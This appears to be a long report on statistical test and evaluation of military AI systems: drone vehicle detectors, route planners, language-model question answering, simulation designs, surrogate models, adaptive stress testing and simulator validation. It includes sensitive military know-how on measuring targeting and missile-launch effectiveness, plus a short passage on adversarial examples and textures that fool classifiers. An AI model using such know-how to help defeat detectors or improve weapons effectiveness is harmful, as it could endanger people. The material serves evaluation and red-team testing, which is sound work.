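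Two models can perform equally in all 16 cells of the drone's matrix and still differ in a village, and no list of factors can reveal this if testers apply it to data like the developer's. Results for one version of a model may also not hold for the next. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 many times with different amounts of random colour change in its training pictures. More colour change made the model more robust to colour and brightness, as intended, but also more sensitive to pose. A team that retested only colour would have missed the new weakness.

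### Changes too small to name

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. In their review of earlier work, Leclerc and colleagues report that a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can alter a classifier's answer on virtually any natural image. The original and altered images have the same background, light, pose and range. They belong to the same cell of any test matrix, even one with every factor a human could name, yet the classifier labels them differently.

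This doesn't make the estimated rate for the cell wrong. A camera is extremely unlikely to record such a pattern by chance, as Alcorn and colleagues point out, so it adds almost nothing to the error rate in ordinary use. The danger comes from an opponent who chooses the input. Some researchers have designed surface textures for objects that mislead a classifier from many camera angles, so an opponent doesn't need to edit the image file. Red teams should look for such weaknesses, because repeated runs in a cell will almost never reveal them.

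### Whether newer models are less sensitive

The evidence on optical images is mixed, and the latest is from 2023. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared 209 models and found that those with higher overall accuracy also did better on each factor, and that those trained on more data did better still. Training methods meant to improve robustness gave no significant gain. The link between overall accuracy and accuracy on each factor is partly automatic, because both are measured on the same photographs. Tests on the *PUG* renders, which avoid this problem, showed no clear link between accuracy and robustness.

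*PUG* also covers early vision-language models, which match pictures with text. Ten such models had to choose between a caption that placed an animal on the left and one that placed it on the right. They were correct between 46.7% and 52.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Further training of one model on 249,986 rendered pictures raised its score from 49.84% to 50.78%. Vision-language models have changed a great deal since then, so these scores should not be used to estimate the performance of current ones, or of optical detectors on drones.

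Shaya recently compared two networks on radar pictures from MSTAR with the vehicle hidden. SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on a large general collection before being adapted to particular tasks, scored 79.2%, while ConvNeXt, which started from ordinary photographs, scored 73.3%. SARATR-X therefore extracted more information from the ground, although the two networks scored equally on whole pictures. Many researchers had expected foundation models to learn the vehicle's features better than networks that started from photographs. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain because its training consisted of filling in hidden parts of radar pictures, but he has not tested this. The comparison covers one foundation model and one training recipe.

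### How much of the error the factors explain

The published accuracies and the variance split from the previous section give a rough estimate of the share of variance that a factor explains. This share is the variance between the factor's levels divided by the total variance of right and wrong answers. The last two rows assume that each level is equally common.

| Model and data | Named factor | Accuracy at each level | Share of variance explained |
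|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer on ImageNet photographs | One of the three worst factors, or none of them | 67%, 84% | 0.4% |
| Radar network trained at a depression angle of 30° | Angle of 15°, 30°, 45° or 60° | 59%, 88%, 71%, 30% | 19% |
| Radar network trained on two scenes | Training scene or new scene | 97%, 23% | 57% |

The first figure covers only three of the sixteen factors. If the error rate for every other factor were also five points from the average, which is a generous assumption, the sixteen together would explain a little over 2%. The annotators' labels are therefore almost no help in predicting which photograph a good classifier will get wrong when the photographs resemble its training data.

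Named factors predict errors much better once conditions move away from the training data. Whether a scene is old or new would still explain about half the variance if only one picture in ten came from a new scene. It is also the factor testers are least able to set, because they must know which scenes the developer used. This factor predicts low accuracy in new scenes, but not which pictures there the network will still get right.

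The shares apply to classifiers, but a detector can also miss an object altogether or report one in an empty field. Alcorn and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv3 on a sample of poses that the classifier Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, and it failed on 75.5% of them. The two models were trained on different photographs, so at least some sensitivity to pose carries over from one kind of model to another. The drone's testers can use these results to choose factors to add, such as the direction a vehicle faces and how busy the background is, but they would have to measure the share for their own detector.

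## Decision models and language models as test subjects

The drone's detector labels whatever image the camera delivers. Suppose the army adds a decision model to choose the drone's route, height and speed. A mission succeeds if the drone finds the vehicles and gets home. The testers can still list factors such as light, terrain and the number of anti-aircraft guns, but the decision model's inputs depend partly on its own earlier choices, which no test matrix can fix in advance.

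### Inputs that the system helps to create

Let oₜ be what the sensors record at step t and aₜ the action that the planner takes. The planner chooses

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where π is the function that training produced. The next observation depends on where aₜ took the drone and on how the opponent responded, so each input is a whole history. With four possible manoeuvres a minute, a 30-minute mission allows 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences of actions before anyone counts the opponent's.

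Testers can still run a designed experiment despite that number. They can set the light and terrain, fly many missions and average over the histories that follow, as they average over images within a cell. When the developer changes the planner, the new version makes different choices and produces different histories, so the testers can't replay recorded missions through it as they can replay video through a new detector. They need new flights, or a simulator that responds to the planner's actions.

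Testers need to treat conditions that arise during a mission differently from factors they set at the start. In this invented comparison, two planners each flew 100 missions from the same starting conditions.

| | Missions under fire | Success under fire | Success otherwise | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 20 | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Planner B | 60 | 40% | 85% | 58% |

Planner B succeeds 12 points less often overall, because its routes pass over the guns more often. But it does better both when it comes under fire and when it does not, so an analyst who entered enemy fire as a factor, alongside light and terrain, would prefer B. Coming under fire is partly a result of the planner's decisions, so holding it constant removes much of the effect that the testers want to measure. They should report it as an outcome or use it to find out why missions failed.

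The opponent also learns. A gun crew that has seen the drone fly up the same valley three times will be waiting for the fourth, so later missions are harder than earlier ones. Testers can bring in a fresh crew for each block of missions, but the results then depend on which crews they get.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the testers want to know about the particular levels they chose, such as day and dusk. It is random if the levels are a sample from a larger set and the testers want to draw conclusions about the whole set. Gun crews are a random factor, since the drone will face crews in war that were not in the test.

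IDA's analysts applied this idea to a drone that carries a radar for finding ships, as described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*. The drone had to locate ships to within 250 metres, and the plan provided for six days of data over a month. Distance to the ship was a fixed factor. Weather and sea conditions made all the errors on one day larger or smaller together, so day was a random factor. A model with both kinds of factor is a mixed model:

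y = β₀ + β₁x + b + ε

Here y is the location error, x the distance, b the deviation shared by all measurements on one day, and ε the remaining variation. If b has variance τ² and ε has variance σ², the average over D days with r measurements each has a standard error of

√(τ²/D + σ²/(Dr))

More measurements per day shrink only the second term. A mixed model can make comparisons between distances more precise, as photographing each vehicle with and without a net would. For average performance on future days, it usually gives a wider interval than an analysis that ignores days, and one that better reflects the uncertainty. Six days are also very few for estimating τ. If the daily deviations follow a normal distribution, τ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times its estimate.

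### Testing a satellite network at three levels

Testers can't fly enough complete missions to explore many histories, so they run most tests on parts of the system. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), a proposal led by researchers at Virginia Tech, uses the example of a hypothetical satellite network that monitors shipping. When the network detects a suspicious vessel, it has to track the vessel while still searching the rest of the ocean. A central controller assigns the satellites their tasks.

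| Level | What is real | Factors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The software, with simulated inputs | Ships' country, type, size and location | Cover many combinations of levels, then add runs where results are uncertain or change sharply |
| Satellite | Hardware and software, with simulated sensor inputs | Difficulty of the scenario, presence of an adversary, weather | Designed experiment |
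| Network and ground crews | The whole deployed system | Crew and scenario | Each crew works through several scenarios |

At the controller level, the team adds unusual ships to records of real traffic. These runs take few resources, so the team can do many of them. It then sorts the scenarios into low, medium and high performance and picks a few from each group to use in the satellite test. At the top level, the number of qualified mission controllers limits the test. Each crew faces several scenarios, so that differences in skill between crews don't distort the comparison of scenarios. At each step, the team accepts fewer test points in exchange for more realism.

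Lanus and colleagues also extended testing beyond launch, because developers send new software to the satellites and the models may keep learning. They noticed that a standard test generator would waste runs on a network of identical satellites. It would count swapping two satellites between orbits as a new test, although the configuration is effectively the same, at least until one satellite has learned something or been damaged.

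The framework is a list of things to consider, and its general advice does not match its example. The advice is to use factorial designs for components and adaptive tests for the whole network, but the example uses adaptive tests for the controller and designed experiments for the levels above it. Lanus and colleagues had no test data and left open whether component results predict mission success. They may not, because the controller's easy and hard scenarios are identified using clean simulated inputs. Late or noisy reports from a real satellite would change the controller's decisions, and other scenarios might then be the hard ones.

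### The Pentagon's advice on autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically in the world, so it applies to a drone's route planner but not to a model that only recommends plans to a commander. The guidebook divides decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means fitting the sensor data to the system's internal picture of the world. Delay, noise or miscalibration in one stage can grow in later ones, so a system can fail even though each component passed its own test. Testing the decision software with perfect inputs will overstate its ability.

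The department estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It recommends several ways to spend a limited number of tests:

- break the mission and the system into separate tasks and behaviours;
- test in rounds, using each round's results to plan the next;
- use Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new data;
- run the system's actual software in simulation, and compare the simulation with live tests;
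- fit a cheap statistical model to each part of a large simulation, and link these models together.

The last recommendation is risky for a closed loop. Testers fit each model over a range of inputs they chose, but once the parts are linked, one part may send the next an input outside that range. Comparison with live missions could reveal this, and the Department of Defense insists that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

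The department also suggests certifying a system one task at a time, as the services do with trainees. The drone's planner might first receive approval for daylight flights over open ground without air defences, and for more tasks as evidence accumulates. This keeps the approved uses close to the tested conditions. It works less well if the planner continues to learn in the field, because the test results then describe only the planner as it was when tested. In the department's example, a vehicle that once got stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and testers have to find out how this changes its behaviour on other brown ground.

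### Factors for a language model

A language model writes text one fragment at a time. It gives every possible next fragment i a score zᵢ, and the software picks one at random with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature setting. When two candidates' scores differ by 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, a source of variation that the drone's detector lacks. The Pentagon's operational test manual for AI leaves out generative models, so testers have had to look elsewhere for a list of factors.

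O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, proposed one in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*. Her example is a system that looks up passages in a collection of documents and has a language model answer from them.

| Source of variation | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| User | Experience, expertise, mental workload, time available |
| Prompt | Jargon, typing errors, false assumptions, number of instructions |
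| Task | Mental complexity, from listing facts to summarising |
| Documents | File type, scan quality, tables, obsolete or contradictory content |
| System | Software version and configuration |
| Answer | Number of sources to combine, whether the right reply is "no" or "I don't know" |

Many of her designs use pairs, such as the same question with and without a typing error. Others test whether a model will contradict its user, by including a false claim in the prompt or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Testers can set that follow-up as a factor, but what a real user types after reading a doubtful answer is a condition that arises during the session, like enemy fire on the drone.

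O'Brien warns that even a simple system has too many factors to test them all. Her tables omit temperature, perhaps because a finished product usually fixes it, but she recommends repeating identical prompts to measure consistency. She also doesn't label any factor as random, though users and their prompts are the obvious candidates because thousands of soldiers who took no part in the test will use the product.

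When a tester scores each answer as right or wrong, the trials should be independent and interchangeable. The model's input for one question must not include earlier questions. Answers to the same user's questions can also be correlated. If ten soldiers ask 20 questions each, and the outcomes for each soldier have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 200 answers carry as much information as about 42 independent ones.

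Scoring adds further error. Developers often have a second language model grade the answers. If the true accuracy is 80% and the grader is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers, the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. O'Brien prefers a jury of human experts for complex tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent grading prompts led GPT-4o-mini to the same majority verdict on only eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a grader's verdict can depend on the wording of its prompt.

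### What wording and temperature change

Experiments on small sets of problems often find that the best prompt depends on the model, which is an interaction between model and prompt. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) crossed four prompts with six temperatures and found that no prompt was best for every model. Accuracy varied across the grid by 15 and 18 points for two small models and by 7 to 12 points for the others. With about 100 problems in each of the 24 cells, the standard error of one cell is 4 or 5 points, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 15 points if the cells were independent. Using the same problems in every cell reduces that spread, but the smaller differences could still be mostly noise. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also reports that a good template for one model does not carry over to another.

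Temperature had a significant effect on six tasks in *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (2025), and zero was the best setting for five of them. The five included logic puzzles and arithmetic, where each question has one right answer.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports contrary evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, changes to the prompt explained only about 0.1% of the variance in the answers after removing the overall mean, which amounts to a typical shift of about one percentage point in accuracy. Temperature explained almost none. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the prompt had no detectable effect. But these are main effects, so a wording that helps one model and harms another could average out to nearly nothing.

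Researchers have also begun to plan such tests as designed experiments. *TCARD* (2026) screens prompt components with two-level designs that limit how many components a prompt contains at once. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) crosses two prompt types, reasoning on or off, four temperatures and 39 mathematics problems, with one answer for each of the 624 combinations. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) instead describes collecting eight answers per combination, which shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing else changes.

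Whether to spend the budget on more questions or more repeats depends on what the tester wants to know. In NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, the institute separated accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. With n questions and k answers to each, the standard errors are

√(σ_w²/(nk)) for the benchmark's own questions

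√(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)) for the larger population

where σ_w² is the variance between repeated answers to one question and σ_b² the variance between questions. Suppose both are 0.08, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. Fifty questions with eight answers each give a standard error of 1.4 points for the benchmark and 4.2 points for the population. Spending the same 400 answers on 400 different questions lowers the second figure to 2 points.

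NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not in the larger population of questions. NIST also compared two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. When they judged logical arguments, the reverse was true, so asking a model several times and taking the majority answer would probably help more with that task.

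### A ranking that reverses

Suppose the army is choosing between two language models to answer questions about intelligence reports. The testers write six versions of the same instruction, all with the same meaning, and ask so many questions under each that chance error is negligible. The invented accuracies are:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 78% | +6 |
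| 2 | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| 3 | 80% | 79% | +1 |
| 4 | 71% | 78% | −7 |
| 5 | 69% | 76% | −7 |
| 6 | 70% | 80% | −10 |
| Average | 76% | 78% | −2 |

A team that used only the first wording would choose model A, and testing more questions would make the team more confident in that choice. Across all six wordings, B is ahead by two points. If the product will use only these six wordings, equally often, wording is a fixed factor and B is the better choice.

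If the six wordings are a sample of what soldiers might type, wording is a random factor and the data are the six differences between the models. Their standard deviation is 6.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 6.9/√6 = 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from B ahead by nine points to A ahead by five, so the test has not shown which model is better. To detect a two-point gap with 80% power, the team would need about 93 wordings.

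Rewording a grader's instructions can change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) graded four models with five rewordings of the instructions. On one set of factual questions, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and one model ranged from first place to last. On a test of open-ended conversation, no ranks changed. A team can't know beforehand whether rewording will change its rankings. *The Wording Effect* (2026) recommends reporting the best and worst accuracy across wordings with the usual single score.

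### When a result on sampled prompts generalises

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, ask how likely a study is to give similar results when repeated at the same size with newly sampled conditions. In their example, three language models must find the checkmating move. The number of worked examples in the prompt is fixed, the board position is random, and each position produces a ranking of the models. They call a study valid if the results of two such replications would differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen probability.

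The measure of difference depends on the research question. If the question is which of two models is best, and there are no ties, their formula reduces to

difference = √2 × |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of prompts on which model A wins in each replication. At a tolerance that Matteucci and Neumann use, the two shares may differ by up to 22 percentage points. If A wins on half of all possible wordings, two studies with six wordings each would agree this closely only 61% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 40 wordings. Halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many.

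The calculation holds only if the testers sample the prompts independently, without looking at results, and give every model every prompt. The conclusion covers only the settings fixed in the study, so changing the task or the number of worked examples requires a new study. It also covers only the pool from which the prompts came, and Matteucci and Neumann note that extending it to unseen conditions requires a pool that represents those conditions.

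In their analysis of a large collaborative benchmark, with 45 language models after filtering, some tasks gave almost perfectly repeatable rankings from very few subtasks. This can happen when most models fail most subtasks and so tie every time. A repeatable ranking may therefore mean only that the test was too hard to separate the models.

If a test team writes six paraphrases of a prompt, it samples only its own phrasing. To draw conclusions about soldiers, the team would have to pick soldiers from the units that will receive the product and collect the prompts they type while doing their own work. These prompts will also go out of date, because soldiers who find that a wording works will use it more often.

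## Space-filling and adaptive designs in simulation

A range crew can fly about eight useful passes a day, while a computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight, so testers can vary many more conditions in a simulator than on a range. But US law does not accept simulation alone as an adequate operational test, as Miller (2023) notes in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*.

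### How the number of runs grows

With k factors, the second-order model has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, and a test needs at least one run for each.

| Factors | Coefficients | Days of flying at eight runs a day | Cells in a two-level full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 3 | 32 |
| 20 | 231 | 29 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 644 | about 10³⁰ |

A simulator that takes five seconds a run would need 61 days to run every combination of 20 two-level factors. If testers treated each of the 1,228,800 numbers in the drone's image as a factor, a model with two-factor interactions would have about 755 billion coefficients. The coefficients would also be useless, because the brightness of one pixel has no consistent effect on whether the detector finds a tank.

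### Screening

Engineers usually expect only a few of their listed factors to matter. They look for those few with a screening design, which estimates main effects and ignores interactions. Two-level designs of this kind come in multiples of four runs, so 24 runs are enough for 20 factors. If five turn out to matter, the team can then fit the 21-coefficient model to them.

The saving is smaller when each run records only a hit or a miss. At a detection rate of 80%, 24 live passes give each main effect a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the team would notice only very large effects. In a simulator, the team could run each of the 24 settings 50 times and reduce the standard error to 2.3 points.

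More runs do not help a screen find a factor that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the detector finds 90% of dark vehicles on sand and of pale vehicles in woodland, but 50% of pale vehicles on sand and of dark vehicles in woodland. The average is 70% for each background and each colour, so a screen would drop both factors, although together they change the rate by 40 points. Screening also assumes that a few factors dominate, but the sixteen factors that annotators marked on ImageNet's photographs together explained little more than 2% of one good classifier's errors. Nor can a screen find a factor that nobody listed.

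### Spreading the runs out

A factorial design puts all its runs at a few levels of each factor, while a space-filling design spreads them across the ranges so that testers can find unexpected features. The best-known kind is the Latin hypercube. For n runs, it divides the range of each factor into n equal slices, puts exactly one run in each slice, and pairs the slices of different factors at random. With 160 simulated passes between 500 and 1,500 metres, each slice is 6.25 metres wide, so exactly eight passes fall between 775 and 825 metres, where the detector in the earlier example missed every vehicle.

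The slices guarantee coverage of one factor at a time, but not of combinations. If range and light increase together from run to run, all the runs lie on a diagonal line, but the plan is still a Latin hypercube. Software therefore compares many hypercubes and keeps one with a good spread, such as the one whose two closest runs are furthest apart. Miller recommends variants for particular cases. A sliced hypercube gives each category, such as each vehicle type, its own well-spread set of runs. Fast flexible filling designs can leave out impossible combinations, such as a high sun at dusk.

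With many factors, even a good design leaves most of the space empty. If testers split each of 15 factors' ranges in half, they get 32,768 boxes, and 240 runs can reach at most 0.7% of them. A failure that occurs only when three particular factors are all in the top fifth of their ranges covers 0.8% of the space, and 240 scattered runs would miss it about 15% of the time.

### Predicting the runs nobody made

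A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that testers fit to a simulator's results and use to predict the results of other runs. A common choice is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. It gives two conditions a distance d apart the correlation

r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where analysts estimate the length scale ℓ from the data. After a single run with result y, the prediction for a condition at distance d is

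m + r(y − m), with standard deviation s√(1 − r²)

Here m is the average result across the envelope and s is the typical deviation from it. With many runs, the model combines all the results, giving more weight to nearby ones and allowing for runs that duplicate each other.

Suppose m is 80%, s is 10 points, ℓ is 200 metres, and a batch of simulated passes at 1,000 metres gives a detection rate of 90%. At 1,100 metres the model predicts 89%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. At 1,400 metres it predicts 81%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, almost the same as the 10 points it would have with no data.

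These intervals are right only if the results vary about as smoothly everywhere as ℓ implies. With batches at 700 and 900 metres, the model's prediction for 800 metres has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, although the detector misses every vehicle there.

Miller recommends Gaussian processes for simulators that always give the same numerical output for the same inputs. For simulators with a random element, he prefers generalised additive models, which add up a separate smooth curve for each factor and are easier to interpret. His example uses 300 runs of a simulated paper aeroplane, varying the throwing speed, the angle and which of three designs is thrown. Distance flown had ridges and several peaks, which a straight-line model fitted to a factorial design would miss. He also advises testers to check the surrogate on a separate set of runs, because a flexible model can fit the data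 it was fitted to well and still predict badly.

### 7,200 simulated air battles

*Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022) used a Latin hypercube to study when a fighter pilot should fire a missile at an opponent beyond visual range. In the simulator, four red aircraft fought four or six blue ones. The researchers varied 15 inputs, including altitude, speed, radar range and how visible the blue aircraft were to radar. They ran each of 240 design points 30 times, with different random seeds to vary the simulator's chance events. Each 30-minute battle took about five seconds to simulate, so the 7,200 runs took ten hours. A two-level full factorial with 30 seeds per combination would have taken 57 days.

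The battles produced 153,606 missile launches, of which 12% destroyed their target. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier to predict from the firing conditions whether a launch would succeed. Precision is the share of predicted kills that were real, recall is the share of real kills that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
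| Always predict a miss | 88.0% | none | 0% | 0 |
| Random forest | 89.5% | 68.6% | 26.2% | 0.379 |
| Random forest with synthetic kills added to the training data | 85.1% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 0.465 |

The model in the last row has the best F1 in the study, but it still missed nearly half of the kills. Its score may also be too high for new conditions. The researchers split the launches at random into training and test data, so launches from the same design point (about 640 per point on average) were in both. Setting aside whole design points for testing would have shown how well the model predicts a battle with a different radar or altitude.

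Using 30 repeats is debatable. Miller prefers designs that never repeat a point, and the same ten hours could have covered 7,200 different conditions. Repeats do let analysts measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

The 12% success rate also depends on the design. The hypercube sampled each range evenly and so included many difficult shots that a pilot might never take, which means the rate doesn't estimate how often the missile would work in a war. The rate also depends on the simulator's assumptions, since any missile that came within 10 metres had a fixed 90% chance of destroying its target. In *PoKER*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) later built a missile simulator in which the chance of a kill depends on the miss distance and the target manoeuvres unpredictably.

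### Choosing the next run

Testers can choose later runs based on earlier results. They can make a few dozen runs, fit a Gaussian process surrogate, make the next run where its uncertainty is largest, and repeat. This tends to put runs at the edges of the ranges, so a better rule picks the run that most reduces the average uncertainty across the envelope. If the drone has to find 75% of vehicles, the team could concentrate on conditions where the predicted rate is close to 75% and still uncertain.

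Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of surrogate to search for the best result. Israelsen, Ahmed and Bennett (2017), in *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to the settings of a computer pilot in simulated dogfights and found that standard methods did not give a reliable surrogate because the outcomes are so volatile. A related paper, *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots* (2016), reports a more accurate surrogate when each round included repeated runs at several settings. Repeats are therefore more useful in a noisy simulator than Miller's general advice suggests.

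### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures instead of accuracy. Researchers developed it for software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The testers let a search algorithm control the disturbances in a simulated mission, such as gusts, haze and the moves of a gun crew. If eₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(eₜ) is its probability, the algorithm looks for the sequence that

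maximises Σₜ log p(eₜ), given that the mission fails

The algorithm scores each simulated mission by how close it came to failure and how likely its disturbances were, then uses the scores to choose which missions to simulate next. The testers get a list of the most plausible failures it found, which a developer can try to fix. The testers have to supply the probabilities of the disturbances themselves, which is reasonable for wind but largely guesswork for an opponent. If the search finds nothing, failures may be rare or the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places.

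Testers can't estimate a system's performance by averaging the results of an adaptive search, because the algorithm is designed to select conditions where the system performs badly. For example, it might make half of its 200 runs in conditions that make up 2% of real missions.

| Conditions | Share of real missions | Search runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crosswind in a narrow valley | 2% | 100 | 100 |
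| Everything else | 98% | 100 | 5 |

The raw failure rate is 105/200, or 52.5%. Weighting each group by its share of real missions gives 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.9%. In general, the corrected estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not, p(xᵢ) is the probability of its conditions in use, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the search chose them. The correction works only if the testers know q and the search could have chosen every condition that occurs in use. Most search algorithms move towards the last failure they found, so q is hard to calculate and the runs within each group are not random draws. A simpler solution is to make a separate batch of randomly chosen runs for the estimate and use the search only to find faults.

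### Combining simulated and live results

Fidelity is how closely a test resembles real use. Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, proposed linking tests of different fidelity through conditional probabilities. For the drone, the idea is

P(found live) = P(found live | found in simulation) × P(found in simulation) + P(found live | missed in simulation) × P(missed in simulation)

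Suppose the team simulates a copy of each of its 160 live passes. The detector finds 80% of the vehicles in each set, and the live and simulated results agree on 85% of the passes. It therefore finds 91% of the live vehicles that it found in simulation and 37.5% of those that it missed. The team can estimate these two rates from the 160 pairs and the simulated detection rate from many thousands of simulated runs. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 223 live passes alone, a useful but modest gain. The estimate also assumes that the two rates hold in conditions where nobody has flown, which the pairs can't confirm.

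Freeman and Wach also used Bayesian updating, which treats earlier evidence as a number of imaginary tests. If the earlier estimate is p₀ with the weight of N tests, and new tests give s successes and f failures, the updated estimate is

(p₀N + s)/(N + s + f)

In their illustration, the starting guess is 40% and the true success rate is 70%. If that guess counts as much as 20 tests, the estimate would still be five points too low on average after 100 new tests. The choice of weight matters even more when the earlier evidence comes from a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts a detection rate of 90%, and the drone then finds only 24 of 40 vehicles in live passes.

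| Weight of the simulation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 passes | 66% |
| 50 passes | 77% |
| 7,200 passes, one for each simulated run | 90% |

An analyst who counts each simulated run as a real one ignores the live test almost completely.

Freeman and Wach expected that testers would need fewer tests if the government had access to a developer's model and training data, but they did not measure any saving. Purdue University and Virginia Tech researchers later reported one. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested the object detector YOLOv8 on simulated video of a car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain, under direct overhead sun and with a quarter of the view blocked. At each step, their method chose the next test, from simulations of differing cost and fidelity, by weighing what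 it would reveal against its cost. They measured uncertainty about a requirement by its entropy,

H = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the system meets it. Entropy is 1 when P is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The researchers stopped when H fell below 0.01, which means they were more than 99.9% sure either way, and reported a 41% lower cost.

That figure comes from one detector in one simulated setting. One of the requirements was an average confidence above 80% in the detector's vehicle predictions. The detector produces this score itself and can give wrong predictions high scores, so a 99.9% probability of meeting that requirement is little evidence of how many vehicles it would miss on a real road.

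### What the test office asks of a simulation

In DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), Gilmore complained that testers had accepted simulations after comparing them with live data by eye and judging the match "close enough". He asked for formal statistical tests and called it "extremely dangerous" to use a simulation outside the conditions in which testers had validated it.

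The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) replaced that memorandum. Under the manual, the service's test agency must accredit a simulation, or formally accept it for a stated use, before the runs that will count as evidence. It sets several conditions:

- live and simulated runs under matching conditions, across as much of the operational envelope as possible;
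- a calculation, such as a power analysis, to justify the number of live runs;
- experimental designs, including space-filling ones, to choose the data;
- no validation with data that the developers used to build or tune the simulation;
- an estimate of the uncertainty in the results.

The power calculation matters because a small live test will seldom reveal a bad simulation. Suppose the drone's simulator predicts a detection rate of 80%. At 80% confidence and 80% power, 160 independent live passes would detect an average error of about 7 points. The ten passes in a single cell, such as netted vehicles at dusk, would detect only an error of about 27 points or more, so the simulator could be badly wrong there without the test revealing it.

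The manual separates random error, which shrinks with more runs, from systematic error, which does not. With a million simulated passes, testers would estimate the simulator's detection rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but that rate could still be 15 points away from the real one. The manual sometimes allows testers to extrapolate from live data using physical laws, but testers of a neural network have no such laws to use.

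Accreditation can be slow. In an annual report on missile defence, DOT&E wrote that it had reported every year since fiscal 2010 that a lack of accredited simulations limited its use of simulation results to measure performance. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, reviewed the research on validating simulations and found that the basic methods were well understood, but applying them to complex, high-dimensional models was still an open problem.

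### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator varies only what its programmers included. A rendered tank may lack the mud, heat haze, sensor noise and video compression found in real drone footage, or the fresh tracks that a detector had learned to rely on. The size and direction of the resulting error are hard to predict. In the earlier rendering experiments, a classifier did worse on the rendered mug than on photographs but better on the rendered baseball, so no single correction would fix both.

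Researchers often make a low-fidelity test by degrading good data. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, the researchers blurred one video to make low-fidelity versions. Blurring removes detail but doesn't add the noise or distortion of a cheap camera. For a second task, they flew two real drones with cameras of different quality, which avoids this problem but costs more. They also compared a detector's performance on video-game and real combat footage, but did not report the size of the difference. Learned image generators, which a later section examines, might produce more realistic pictures than a game engine.

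The drone's route planner takes positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, so rendering matters less. The main gap between simulation and reality is then the opponent's behaviour. In the Brazilian air battles, the red pilots always fired at 60% of the missile's calculated maximum range. A real opponent who noticed that the blue side had planned around that distance would fire from a different one.

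## Checking which combinations of conditions a dataset contains

Test teams usually have some data before they fly or simulate anything, such as the developer's training images, test images and footage from units that already use the drone. A simple count can show which combinations of conditions those data lack. Software testers developed this kind of count to choose tests for programs with many settings.

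### Every pair in five runs

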